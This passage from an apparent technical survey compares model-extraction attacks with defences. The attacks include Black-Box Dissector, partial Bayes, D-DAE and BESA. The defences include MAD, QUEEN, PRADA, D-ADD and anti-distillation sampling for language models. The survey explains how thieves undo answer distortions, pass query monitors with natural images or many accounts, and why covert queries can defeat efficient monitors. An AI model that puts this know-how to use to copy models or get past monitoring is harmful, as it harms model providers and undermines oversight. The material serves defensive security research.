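*Black-Box Dissector* removes most of this remaining protection. It covers parts of photographs and trains the substitute partly on the substitute's own averaged predictions. The table shows the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30,000 queries, with MAD at two strengths.

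| | No defence | MAD, weaker | MAD, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 74.4% | 71.8% | 58.0% |
| ActiveThief (entropy rule) | 74.2% | 72.1% | 65.8% |
| Black-Box Dissector without averaging | 79.0% | 78.9% | 76.5% |
| Black-Box Dissector | 80.5% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Target's own accuracy | 91.6% | 91.6% | 89.5% |

The stronger setting lowered the accuracy of Knockoff Nets' substitute by 16.4 points but that of *Black-Box Dissector*'s by only 1.2, so the newer attack avoided about 92% of the defence's effect. The older attacks' undefended scores match the paper's hard-label results, which suggests that they used labels too, so discarding the probabilities probably doesn't explain the newer attack's advantage. The paper attributes the advantage to averaging, which stops the substitute from memorising the wrong labels that MAD adds to the training set. On this task MAD reduced the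 target's accuracy more than the substitute's, so the newer attack breaks the defence here.

GRAD² has passed only an easier test, against an attacker that trained in the ordinary way, without *Black-Box Dissector*'s protection against wrong labels. Mazeika and colleagues trained substitutes on the top class of each altered answer, and in most settings these had a higher error than substitutes trained on the altered probabilities. As the defence became more aggressive, however, it harmed training on the labels less than training on the probabilities.

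Attackers who keep only the predicted label lose more accuracy on some tasks than on others. When Orekondy and colleagues ran Knockoff Nets on undefended targets, training on labels instead of probabilities lowered the substitute's accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.4 points on CUB200. Altering the probabilities therefore helps the defender much more when there are 200 similar classes than when there are ten distinct ones.

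### Reversing the distortion

An attacker who knows or guesses the distortion rule can easily recover the original probabilities if the rule is one-to-one, meaning that no two clean answers produce the same altered one. The altered answer then still contains all the original information. For example, suppose the provider squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so that 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become roughly 0.883, 0.113 and 0.0045. The attacker can recover the original values by taking square roots and rescaling again.

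Reverse sigmoid deliberately maps some different predictions to the same output. For example, with two classes, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the defence returns a probability of 0.76 for cat whether the target's original probability was 0.82 or 0.999. The attacker can't calculate which it was from that output. With $K$ classes, up to $2^K$ original predictions can produce the same output.

Lee and colleagues tested this by training a small network to reverse the distortion. They gave it 16,670 real pairs of clean and altered answers from the target, which an actual attacker would not have. The network recovered some of the lost information, but a substitute trained on its output agreed with the target on only 22% of inputs, compared with 78% for a substitute trained on labels.

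Even if exact recovery is impossible, some guesses are better than others. The Bayes estimate is the average of all the clean answers that could have produced the altered one, weighted by how likely each is:

$$R(\tilde y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid \tilde Y = \tilde y\,].$$

No estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the Bayes estimate. If nine out of ten answers of 0.76 come from a true probability of 0.999 and the rest from 0.82, the Bayes estimate is about 0.98. This is close to the true probability in most cases, although the attacker can't reverse the distortion exactly.

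The attacker needs to know which clean answers are likely, and can find out by simulating the defence. Chen and colleagues describe an attack called partial Bayes, which samples possible clean answers, some independently and some near a given answer. It stores them with their altered versions in a lookup table, which it uses to estimate the clean answer behind each response from the target.

D-DAE trains networks for this job, and does not need to know in advance which defence the provider uses:

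1. Train several models on public data, so that their clean answers are available.
2. Apply a range of known defences to those answers.
3. Train classifiers to recognise each defence from the answers it produces.
4. Train another network to turn altered answers back into clean ones.
5. Identify the target's defence, pass its answers through the recovery network, and train the substitute on the result.

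An improved version, D-DAE+, trains the recovery network on the lookup table from partial Bayes.

### ModelGuard and QUEEN

ModelGuard is a reply to these recovery attacks, based on information theory. For $M$ answers with $K$ classes each, Chen and colleagues give the limit behind it:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert R(\tilde Y)-Y\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{MK}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{MK}\,h(Y\mid\tilde Y)\Big).$$

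The conditional entropy $h(Y\mid\tilde Y)$ measures how uncertain the clean answers remain to someone who has seen the altered ones. If the uncertainty about each probability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, no recovery method can have a typical error below 0.1. A one-to-one distortion leaves no uncertainty, so the lower limit on the error is zero.

The limit applies to the probabilities, not to the substitute's accuracy. An attacker can be very unsure whether the original probability for cat was 0.75 or 0.95 and still know that the answer was cat. The version of ModelGuard that Chen and colleagues tested alters each answer to raise the substitute's loss as much as a set constraint allows, but leaves the top class unchanged.

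QUEEN, Chen and colleagues' own defence, tries to make the substitute learn in the wrong direction. During ordinary training with a soft label $y$, the push on the substitute's score for each class is $y - q$, where $q$ is the substitute's current prediction. QUEEN returns

$$\tilde y = 2q - y,$$

so the push becomes $\tilde y - q = q - y$, the exact opposite. If the true answer is 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for ship, and the substitute predicts 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, QUEEN returns 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. The true answer would have raised the score for cat and lowered the other two, but the altered one does the reverse. When the formula gives a negative number, QUEEN returns the valid list of probabilities that points in the closest direction. The provider doesn't know $q$, so it uses the average prediction of several models that it trained on parts of its own data.

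QUEEN reverses answers only for queries that look dangerous, because reversed answers can name the wrong class. It maps inputs to points on a plane, where each class forms a cluster. It treats the area around each cluster's centre as sensitive, because examples from there made better training data in the authors' tests. Each query covers a small circle, and QUEEN starts to reverse its answers once a client's queries have covered a set share of the sensitive area. For queries outside that area, QUEEN keeps the right class but moves the answers towards the decision boundary.

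Chen and colleagues tested all these defences against the recovery attacks. The table shows the accuracy of substitutes for a CIFAR-10 target when attackers used up to 50,000 queries from a general image collection.

| Attack | No defence | Reverse sigmoid | MAD | ModelGuard | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers used as received | 87.4% | 85.3% | 84.6% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| Labels only | 83.8% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 81.2% |
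| Averaging over altered photographs | 86.2% | 82.3% | 80.2% | 70.7% | 10.0% |
| D-DAE | 87.4% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 64.7% | 78.2% |
| D-DAE+ | 87.4% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 58.2% | 50.2% |
| Partial Bayes | 87.4% | 85.9% | 87.2% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Target's own accuracy | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 90.0% |

If an attacker uses the answers as received, QUEEN reduces the substitute's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. Partial Bayes brings it back to 84.2%, recovering 96% of the lost accuracy. The substitute is then only 3.2 points less accurate than it would be without the defence, while customers lose 2.7 points. ModelGuard lowers the substitute's accuracy by 2.3 points and leaves the target's unchanged. Recovery networks are unreliable, as both versions of D-DAE did worse against ModelGuard than using its answers as received. An attacker would therefore have to try several methods and compare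 the resulting substitutes on a labelled test set.

The defences did better on harder tasks. On CUB200, the best attack on QUEEN produced a substitute with 70.2% accuracy, compared with 80.8% without a defence, and the target lost only 1.7 points of accuracy. When the provider returned only labels, the best attack reached 76.5%. QUEEN therefore protected the target better than hiding the probabilities did, so the attacks weakened it on this task without breaking it.

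ModelGuard has less of an advantage over hard labels, and the tests may exaggerate it. Since ModelGuard never changes the top class, an attacker can discard the probabilities and use any attack that works on a label-only API. On CIFAR-100, averaging labels over altered versions of each photograph gave a substitute with 61.4% accuracy. Chen and colleagues list 59.1% as the best result against ModelGuard, but they averaged its altered probabilities rather than its labels. An attacker who averaged the labels should therefore reach at least about 61.4%, compared with 66.7% for an undefended target.

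These results come from QUEEN's own designers, who did not test it against *Black-Box Dissector*. They concede that QUEEN's protection is limited when a recovery network gets the top class right. QUEEN also has to add up each client's queries, so its reversed answers depend on recognising the client. Monitors and defences that alter only the answers to unusual inputs have the same problem. Answering 1,000 queries took 1.3 seconds without a defence, 2.5 with ModelGuard, 4.3 with QUEEN and 30.8 with MAD.

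### Recovering an encoder's vectors

An encoder outputs a vector with no top class, so an attacker can't fall back on the label. This ought to make perturbation more effective. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which altering the vectors lowered a substitute encoder's accuracy on later classification tasks from 78.1% to 42.1%.

BESA applies the same idea as D-DAE to encoders. The attacker trains 128 encoders on public data and applies known defences to their vectors. For each defence $k$, one network learns to detect it and another, $G_k$, learns to restore the clean vector by minimising

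$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(G_k(E^k(x)),\ E(x)\big)\big],$$

where $E(x)$ is the clean vector and $E^k(x)$ the altered one. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ worked best when it measured the angle between the two vectors. In the actual attack, BESA checks each vector from the target, picks the defence that the detectors consider most likely, and passes the vector through the matching network. A provider that switches between defences at random therefore gains little.

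Ren and colleagues added BESA to three existing attacks and tested them against rounding, random noise, and a defence that keeps only the largest entries of a vector and sets the rest to zero. On CIFAR-10 with random noise, BESA raised the accuracy of one attack, StolenEncoder, from 62.3% to 78.6%. The largest improvement was 24.6 points, on MNIST with rounding and noise combined. The smallest were on ImageNette, a small set of ordinary photographs, where BESA sometimes added less than 5 points.

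Rounding and setting entries to zero both destroy information, so BESA can't reverse them exactly. It presumably works because the entries of a clean vector are related, which lets a network estimate the missing ones from the rest. The tested defences were also simple, and none was designed to make recovery difficult in the way ModelGuard is.

BESA still helped when the provider used a defence that BESA had not been trained on. With networks trained only on rounding and zeroed entries, it raised StolenEncoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a noise defence from 60.7% to 71.2%. The gains in the main results are large, but those results do not include the same attacks on undefended encoders, so they do not show what share of the defences' effect BESA undid.

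Chen and colleagues suggest that the computation needed to train extra models and classifiers may discourage recovery attacks. BESA's slowest step, training the recovery networks, took four to nine hours per dataset on a machine with two consumer graphics cards. The attacker trains these networks once and can reuse them against other encoders.

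## Can a provider recognise a thief by unusual queries?

A provider that could tell thieves from customers could give thieves useless answers without weakening the answers customers get. Many defences try to tell them apart, assuming that queries sent to copy a model look different from honest ones. Some defences judge each input separately and give wrong answers to unfamiliar ones. Others monitor everything a client sends for patterns.

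### Wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, noticed that the attacks of the time sent mostly out-of-distribution inputs, and that a classifier tends to be less confident on those. Their defence, Adaptive Misinformation, therefore uses the target's highest class probability, $y_{\max}$, to measure how familiar an input is. It returns a mixture of two models' answers:

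$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

Here $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ is a model trained to be wrong, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\nu$ sets how sharply the mixture changes. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, so the mixture shifts almost entirely from one model to the other within a narrow range around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, if the target's top probability for a photograph is 0.91, $\alpha$ is about 0.00005 and the client gets essentially the target's answer. If the top probability is 0.89, the client gets essentially the answer from $\hat f$.

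The misleading model learns by minimising $-\ln(1-\hat f_y(x))$, where $\hat f_y(x)$ is the probability it gives the correct class. The loss is 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.01 when it is 0.01, so the model learns to avoid the right answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi preferred a separate model because MAD's altered answers stay correlated with the true ones, and a thief can learn from that correlation. They also trained the target to spread its probability evenly over the classes for unrelated images, so that its confidence would separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones more clearly.

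In one test, the Knockoff Nets attack used 50,000 queries to try to copy a classifier of 17 flower species. The substitute model reached 14.3% accuracy when the target was defended by Adaptive Misinformation and 63.6% when it was defended by MAD. Both defences were set so that the target was about 91% accurate, compared with 98.2% undefended, so honest customers lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

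The defence uses only an input and the target's confidence in it. A thief's clear photograph of a cat produces the same confidence as a customer's, so both get the true answer. Raising the threshold would catch more of the thief's inputs, but it would also give false answers to more customers, starting with those who send blurred or oddly lit photographs. Kariyappa and Qureshi accept this limit. They designed the defence for attackers who have little in-distribution data, and argue that such an attacker would need far more queries to collect enough true answers. Public datasets and image generators have since made suitable inputs much easier to get.

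They also discuss an attacker who uses an answer's confidence to judge whether it is genuine. They propose making the two models equally confident, but tested neither the attack nor the remedy.

### Training on the false answers anyway

*Black-Box Dissector* weakened Adaptive Misinformation using general ImageNet photographs as queries, without a special supply of in-distribution data. The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 30,000 queries at three threshold settings.

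| | No defence | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 74.4% | 74.1% | 73.6% | 55.0% |
| ActiveThief (entropy rule) | 74.2% | 71.6% | 64.8% | 51.1% |
| Black-Box Dissector without averaging | 79.0% | 78.7% | 73.6% | 61.8% |
| Black-Box Dissector | 80.5% | 80.0% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Target's own accuracy | 91.6% | 91.2% | 89.1% | 85.1% |

At its strictest setting, Adaptive Misinformation reduced the performance of Knockoff Nets by 19.5 points and that of the newer attack by 6.1, so the newer attack avoided about 69% of the effect. Customers lost 6.4 points, slightly more than a thief using the newer attack. The defence is therefore a poor trade-off on this task, although a 6-point loss may still matter to a thief.

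Most of the attack's resistance comes from averaging the substitute's own predictions, and it loses 17 points without this step. The attack worked even though the thief's inputs could be as unusual as the defence requires, so the mistake was to assume that false answers ruin a substitute. ActiveThief did badly, perhaps because its entropy rule picks images for which the substitute's predictions are uncertain, and the target's predictions are likely to be uncertain for those too.

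### Models that disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Ensemble of Diverse Models, a later defence by Kariyappa and colleagues, works without deciding whether an input is unusual. The provider trains several models to agree on in-distribution inputs and give different answers elsewhere, then sends different queries to different models. One model may label a photograph of a teapot "truck", while another labels a nearly identical photograph "frog". A substitute trained on such answers has to fit contradictory labels. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) attributes the protection to this disagreement. Every model labels a clear photograph of a cat "cat", so here too an in-distribution query gets a correct answer.

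*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares both defences under Knockoff Nets. For a CIFAR-10 target, the attacker sent 50,000 images from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with it. The substitute reached 87.1% accuracy with no defence, 77.2% with Adaptive Misinformation and 68.5% with the ensemble. On handwritten digits, where the attacker sent pictures of clothing, the ensemble cut accuracy much more, from 97.2% to 51.3%. CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks and wolves, which look somewhat like the trucks and dogs in CIFAR-10, and this may explain why it is a better source of queries. The comparison may not be fully matched, because for a CIFAR-100 target the substitute did slightly better with Adaptive Misinformation (51.0%) than with no defence (49.3%).

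MISLEADER, a defence from 2025, does not assume that thieves send out-of-distribution inputs. It treats protection as two nested training problems. In the inner one, a simulated thief queries the target with altered copies of ordinary data and trains the best substitute it can from the answers. In the outer one, the provider adjusts the target to make that substitute worse while keeping answers accurate for honest users. The provider then answers queries with an ensemble of distilled models of different designs, since a single model might protect only against the kind of substitute used in the simulation.

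MISLEADER has a better starting point than defences that assume thieves have bad data, but it must still serve customers, which limits what it can achieve. A target model that stays accurate on ordinary photographs still gives a thief correct labels for them, and Shafran and colleagues found such labels about as useful as full probabilities. MISLEADER can withhold information beyond the label, and it can give misleading answers to inputs that customers don't send. How much this helps against a real attacker depends on how closely that attacker resembles the simulated one.

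### PRADA's test of distances

PRADA, the best-known monitor, ignores what a client's images show and looks only at how far apart they are. *PRADA* (2018) starts from the fact that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, almost follows a bell curve. Honest queries should behave similarly. The attacks of the time began with a few natural images and then altered them in steps of a fixed size, so many of their distances were nearly the same. For each client, the monitor does the following:

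1. It takes the class that the target assigns to a new query and finds the nearest stored query of that class.
2. It adds the distance between the two to the client's list.
3. It stores the new query for later comparisons only if the distance is large enough, which saves memory.
4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and calculates how closely the rest fit a bell curve.
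5. It raises an alarm if the fit falls below a threshold $\delta$.

The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W = \frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\, d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2},$$

where $d_{(1)} \le \dots \le d_{(n)}$ are the distances in order, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from what a sample from a bell curve would look like. $W$ is close to 1 for a good fit. Five distances are too few for PRADA but enough to show the idea. An honest client's distances might be 7.1, 8.4, 9.0, 9.8 and 11.2, which give a $W$ of about 1.00. A thief who sends one new image and four altered ones might produce 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 9.5, which give 0.56.

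On handwritten digits with $\delta = 0.95$, PRADA detected all three attacks in the test without a false alarm. It took 5,560 queries to detect one attack, and 120 and 140 to detect the other two. Those two were detected soon after they switched from natural images to altered ones, which they did after 100 queries. For the stronger of the two, which PRADA's designers had devised themselves, the 100 natural images were enough to build a substitute with about 83% fidelity. Another 102,300 queries would have raised it to 98%, so the attacker had already gained most of the achievable fidelity before the alarm. On German traffic signs, a harder task, the same attack had reached only 32% fidelity before it began sending altered images.

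PRADA's threshold was also a problem on traffic signs. At 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed the stronger attack completely. At 0.94, it caught the attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms over an honest client whose queries were close together because they were successive pictures of the same sign, such as a car would send while approaching it. The PRADA paper says that the monitor may not be usable everywhere.

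The paper also simulates an adaptive attacker who knows the threshold and pads the attack with extra queries to restore the bell curve. The padding would take at least three to ten times as many queries as the attack itself, depending on the attack and the dataset. The number could be higher in practice, because the simulation used only distances, and several simple ways of producing images to match them failed. On this evidence, PRADA does increase the number of queries needed for attacks that depend on altered images.

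### Why natural photographs pass

PRADA does not compare a client's queries with the target's training data. A thief who sends thousands of unrelated natural photographs, as Knockoff Nets does, sends no altered images and uses no fixed step size. The distances between these photographs vary for the same reasons as those between a customer's images, so the test has no unusual pattern to detect. PRADA's designers assumed a thief with few natural images, and they describe attacks that use large collections as a different case.

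Mei and colleagues measured how often PRADA fails in that case. They set its threshold to accept 95% of honest queries, then counted how many of the thief's queries it accepted. For a CIFAR-10 target and a thief sending CIFAR-100 images, it accepted 95.5%, so it did not distinguish the thief's queries from honest ones. Across eleven comparisons, PRADA accepted between 18% and 100% of the thief's queries, and it did best on a flower classifier queried with photographs of rooms. In a separate check, mixing in-distribution photographs with unrelated ones made little difference to the shape of the distance distribution, even when the in-distribution share was 30%.

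PRADA is therefore broken as a general defence against model stealing, although it may still work against the attacks it was built to detect. It now offers little protection, because most attacks that produce accurate substitutes use natural or realistic images.

### SEAT, VarDetect and HODA

Three monitors from 2021 compare queries by measures other than the distance between raw pixels. SEAT, which counts near-duplicates, uses an encoder trained to give an image and its slightly altered versions almost the same vector, so it can recognise an altered copy even when many pixels have changed. It still relies on the attack producing near-duplicates, which a collection of distinct photographs doesn't contain.

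VarDetect and HODA compare a client's queries with a sample of normal ones, so in principle they can detect natural photographs of subjects that normal clients don't send. VarDetect compresses each query into a short vector and checks whether the client's vectors are distributed like those of the normal sample. HODA measures how hard each query is for the target, using copies of the target saved at different stages of training. A query counts as easy if the early copies already give it the same label as the fully trained target. A clear photograph of a ship is usually easy, while an image that belongs to no class may change label until late in training. HODA then compares the client's mix of easy and hard queries with the normal mix.

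Both monitors work only if the thief's queries differ from honest ones in the property being measured. If a thief sends photographs of the right classes, in roughly the proportions that customers send, their vectors and difficulty should be similar to those of honest queries. Oliynyk and colleagues predict that monitors would not flag such inputs, but this remains untested.

The original tests of these three monitors cannot answer this question, because Stable Diffusion, which generated some of Oliynyk and colleagues' inputs, only appeared in 2022. Their 2023 survey lists no successful attack on any of the three, but its evidence that the monitors work comes from the monitors' own designers.

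### D-ADD: comparing an account with the training data

D-ADD, the defence that Mei and colleagues propose, works on the features that the target computes just before its final answer. For each class, the provider stores the mean $\mu_c^r$ and covariance $\Sigma_c^r$ of the training images' features. For each account it keeps the last $N$ queries, usually 16 or 32, sorts them by predicted class and calculates the same statistics, $\mu_c^a$ and $\Sigma_c^a$. With $n_c$ of the $N$ queries in class $c$, the account's score is

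$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\Big(\lVert\mu_c^r-\mu_c^a\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\big[\Sigma_c^r+\Sigma_c^a-2(\Sigma_c^r\Sigma_c^a)^{1/2}\big]\Big).$$

If each image had a single feature, the expression in large brackets would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across the training images of cats. A customer's cat images, with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2.5, would score 1.25. A thief's teapot images that the target misclassifies as cats might have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, which would give a score of 26. When the score passes a threshold, D-ADD returns random labels.

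Because D-ADD groups images by class, a customer who sends only cats and dogs doesn't look suspicious merely for sending no ships. D-ADD also allows for customers whose photographs differ from the training set in background or resolution. Before calculating the score, it moves each image's features part of the way towards the centres of the classes that the target considers likely. If the target is sure that an image with a feature value of 7 is a cat, moving it halfway to the cat centre of 10 gives 8.5. An image that the target can't place moves towards several centres at once, so it ends up little closer to any of them. On CIFAR-100, this adjustment cut the share of the thief's queries that D-ADD accepted from over 30% to under 5%, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of honest queries.

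In the main tests, D-ADD reduced every substitute to roughly the accuracy of guessing. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the substitute trained with Knockoff Nets fell from 87.1% to 12.4%, while the target lost no accuracy on its test images. The substitute's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 10.5% for the data-free attack DFME, and from 89.0% to 10.2% for a similar attack that used only hard labels. These were by far the largest reductions of any defence in the comparison. Checking a query took less than 5 milliseconds.

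Mei and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack in which the thief mixes some in-distribution images evenly among unrelated ones. The table shows the resulting substitutes' accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| In-distribution images | All queries, no defence | All queries, D-ADD | In-distribution images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.4% | 11.0% | 36.3% |
| 5,000 | 89.4% | 27.5% | 70.5% |

They count this as a success because the mixture does worse than the in-distribution images alone, so the thief gains nothing by adding unrelated ones. But the thief can still send only in-distribution images, which D-ADD should answer correctly because honest customers send them too. With 5,000 of them, the defence lowers the thief's best result from 89.4% to 70.5%, a drop of about 19 points, compared with 62 in the middle columns. A better starting network could reduce the thief's loss further. In *Attackers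 Can Do Better*, a pretrained substitute reached 82.3% with only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Mei and colleagues reply that a thief with enough in-distribution data doesn't need to steal the model. This argument is less convincing where labels are expensive.

Every attacker in the tests who used natural images sent pictures from the wrong classes, such as clothing to a digit classifier or rooms to a flower classifier. The tests used photographs of the right classes, from another dataset called STL-10, as honest customers' queries. A detector adjusted to accept such photographs from customers may well also accept them from a thief. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, an attack using 10,000 photographs from CINIC-10, another dataset with the right classes, produced a substitute with 84.8% accuracy. The experiments did not test D-ADD against that attack or against realistic generated images, so its near-perfect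 results apply only to thieves with clearly different data.

The defence may also harm customers more than the unchanged test accuracy suggests, because the test images came from the same source as the training set. For STL-10 customers, Mei and colleagues report detection with the threshold set to accept 95% of honest queries, so one honest query in twenty would get a random answer.

Like PRADA, D-ADD judges each account separately, and both papers acknowledge that a thief can evade detection by spreading queries across many accounts. Mei and colleagues expect the thief to need thousands of accounts, because D-ADD examines such short stretches of queries. They base this estimate on attacks that need 6 million to 20 million queries, although their own test of Knockoff Nets used at most 60,000.

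### Charging more for informative queries

A provider that isn't sure who is a thief can demand extra computation for suspicious queries instead of refusing them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* describes a system that does this with computational puzzles. An honest customer flagged by mistake then loses some computing time, whereas a monitor that blocks accounts would cut that customer off from the service.

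The protection depends on the number of queries as well as the difficulty of the puzzles. If each puzzle takes 10 seconds, an attack with 20 million queries needs more than six years of computing on one machine, while an attack with 10,000 queries needs 28 hours. Because attacks now need fewer queries, this defence is less effective than it was, even if its measure of information works perfectly.

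The measure is also likely to be least useful against attackers with good data, because a query that resembles ordinary traffic should get a puzzle of ordinary difficulty. The paper's own adaptive attacks date from January 2022, before attackers could use Stable Diffusion, so they don't show how hard the puzzles would be for realistic generated images.

### When no efficient observer can tell the difference

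Every monitor so far has a particular weakness, but a better one might work. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines whether any monitor could be proved secure. It considers all defences that try to detect theft from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches thieves and stops them from reverse engineering the model.

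Suppose the monitor accepts only clients whose queries look like random draws from honest traffic. A thief who passes then seems to gain no more than someone who is given random inputs with the target's answers. If nobody can learn the model efficiently from such examples, the thief can't either. Karchmer shows how assuming this kind of hardness leads to a security proof for a monitor that is both complete and sound.

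The weak step is the assumption that queries that only look random can't be more useful than truly random ones. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, had already studied such queries in a different setting, where a scientist has to run experiments through an untrusted intermediary, for example in drug design, and wants to hide what the experiments are for. Their method uses a secret to construct queries that look random to anyone without it. Whoever holds the secret can extract information from the answers that truly random queries would not have given.

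The disguise relies on a problem called learning parity with noise. The problem starts with a secret string of bits, such as 101. Every string of the same length has a parity, which is odd or even depending on how many 1s it shares with the secret in the same positions. The parity is odd for 110, which shares one, and even for 101, which shares two. Given enough strings with their correct parities, anyone can find the secret by solving linear equations. If a random tenth of the parities are wrong, nobody knows a fast method for long secrets. Cryptographers assume that none exists, and Karchmer uses a stronger, "subexponential" version of this assumption, which also rules out many much slower algorithms.

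Under that assumption, Karchmer proved that no efficient monitor can be both complete, in a basic sense, and sound for models computable by a polynomial-size decision tree. Polynomial size means that the number of tests in the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input features. The same attack gets past all such monitors, because a monitor that could detect it would also solve the parity problem.

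A neural network can compute whatever a decision tree computes, so the result implies that no efficient monitor of this kind can be provably secure for every neural network. A monitor might still work for a given image classifier, which may not correspond to any decision tree of reasonable size.

Whether a thief can avoid detection also depends on what honest queries look like. Karchmer extends the covert method to inputs whose features are independent of one another, under some further conditions, but only for models that depend on very few features (on the order of ten for a model with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs). The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Queries that imitate independent features would look like noise beside a customer's photographs, and a monitor could easily detect them.

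The theorem also describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem. It doesn't give the number of queries the attack would need against a particular model, so a strict query limit might still stop the attack. The theorem also assumes that the observer has limited computing power, and *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) attaches the same condition to the guarantees of covert learning. Finally, the theorem covers only defences that examine queries, not checks on a client's identity or payment details.

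The encouraging proof assumes a model that is hard to learn from random honest inputs. That assumption is doubtful for image classifiers, even without covert attacks, because Oliynyk and colleagues' substitute came within two percentage points of its target's accuracy using 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images.

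## Can altered text stop a language model from being copied?

An attacker who steals a classifier can ignore altered probabilities and train on the label. The final answer is the closest thing to a label in a language model's response, but Jiang's tests suggest that a substitute learns very little mathematics from answers without reasoning. An attacker who wants the target's reasoning ability therefore needs its reasoning traces, which are long and contain plenty of text for anti-distillation defences to alter.

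### Antidistillation sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each according to a set of probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes these probabilities so that the model more often picks tokens that would harm another model trained on them.

The provider can't see the attacker's substitute, so it uses a proxy, a small language model that stands in for it. It first computes the gradient $g$ of the proxy's loss on a task it wants to protect, such as a set of mathematics problems. Moving the proxy's parameters $\phi$ a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$ makes the proxy slightly worse at the task. The provider keeps both versions and compares them on every possible next token $y$:

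$$\hat\Delta(y) = \frac{\log p_{\phi+\epsilon g}(y) - \log p_{\phi}(y)}{\epsilon}.$$

If the worse version gives a token a higher probability than the original does, $\hat\Delta$ is positive, and training on that token would push the proxy in the harmful direction. The target then draws its next token from

$$\tilde p(y) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(y) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(y)\Big),$$

where $p$ is the target's own distribution, $\tau$ is the temperature (a setting for how random the text is) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. With $\lambda = 0$, the target writes normally.

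The provider needs to know how much one training step on $y$ would change the proxy's task loss. For a small step, that change is proportional to the inner product of $g$ and the gradient of $\log p_\phi(y)$. Computing it directly would take a separate gradient for each of tens of thousands of tokens. But this inner product is also the rate at which $\log p_\phi(y)$ changes along $g$, so the provider can estimate it for every token by running the two versions of the proxy once each and comparing their log-probabilities.

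Suppose the target gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, with $\hat\Delta$ values of −5 and 5. With $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64, which makes the harmful token more likely than the other. Starting probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 would become 0.95 and 0.05. The defence therefore has the most influence when the target gives several tokens similar probabilities.

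Savani and colleagues protected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B, from a different model family, as the substitute. They report that the target could keep 70% accuracy while the substitute became less accurate than it was before distillation. Raising the temperature can also spoil traces for training, but the target's accuracy had to drop to 20% before the substitute's fell below its pre-distillation level. Keeping only 70% accuracy is still a large loss for customers, about 20 points below the undefended target on GSM8K, which most of these tests use.

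### Retraining the target or rewriting its traces

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, put the defence into the model itself. They retrain only the target's last layer, which produces the token probabilities. In simplified notation, the loss for token $t$ is

$$-\log p_\theta(y_t) \;-\; \lambda\, m_t\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\Vert\, q_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the last layer's weights and $q_1,\dots,q_N$ are the predictions of $N$ proxies. The first term rewards correct text. The second rewards predictions that differ from the proxies', as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer, so the second term does not directly distort the answer.

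Li and colleagues report that the target's accuracy stayed the same or improved, while substitutes did far worse. Their main illustration uses Qwen3-8B as the target and Llama-3.2-1B as the substitute. They also state a theorem that distilling from the altered target gives a worse substitute. The theorem assumes most of what needed proving, which is that text that is hard for the proxies to learn from is also hard for other models.

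A provider can also rewrite the trace after it is finished. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests instructing a language model to make the trace less useful for training, and using gradients to find harmful changes. Swapping 30 individual tokens had little effect. An optimised version worked much better, cutting the substitute's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to guessing.

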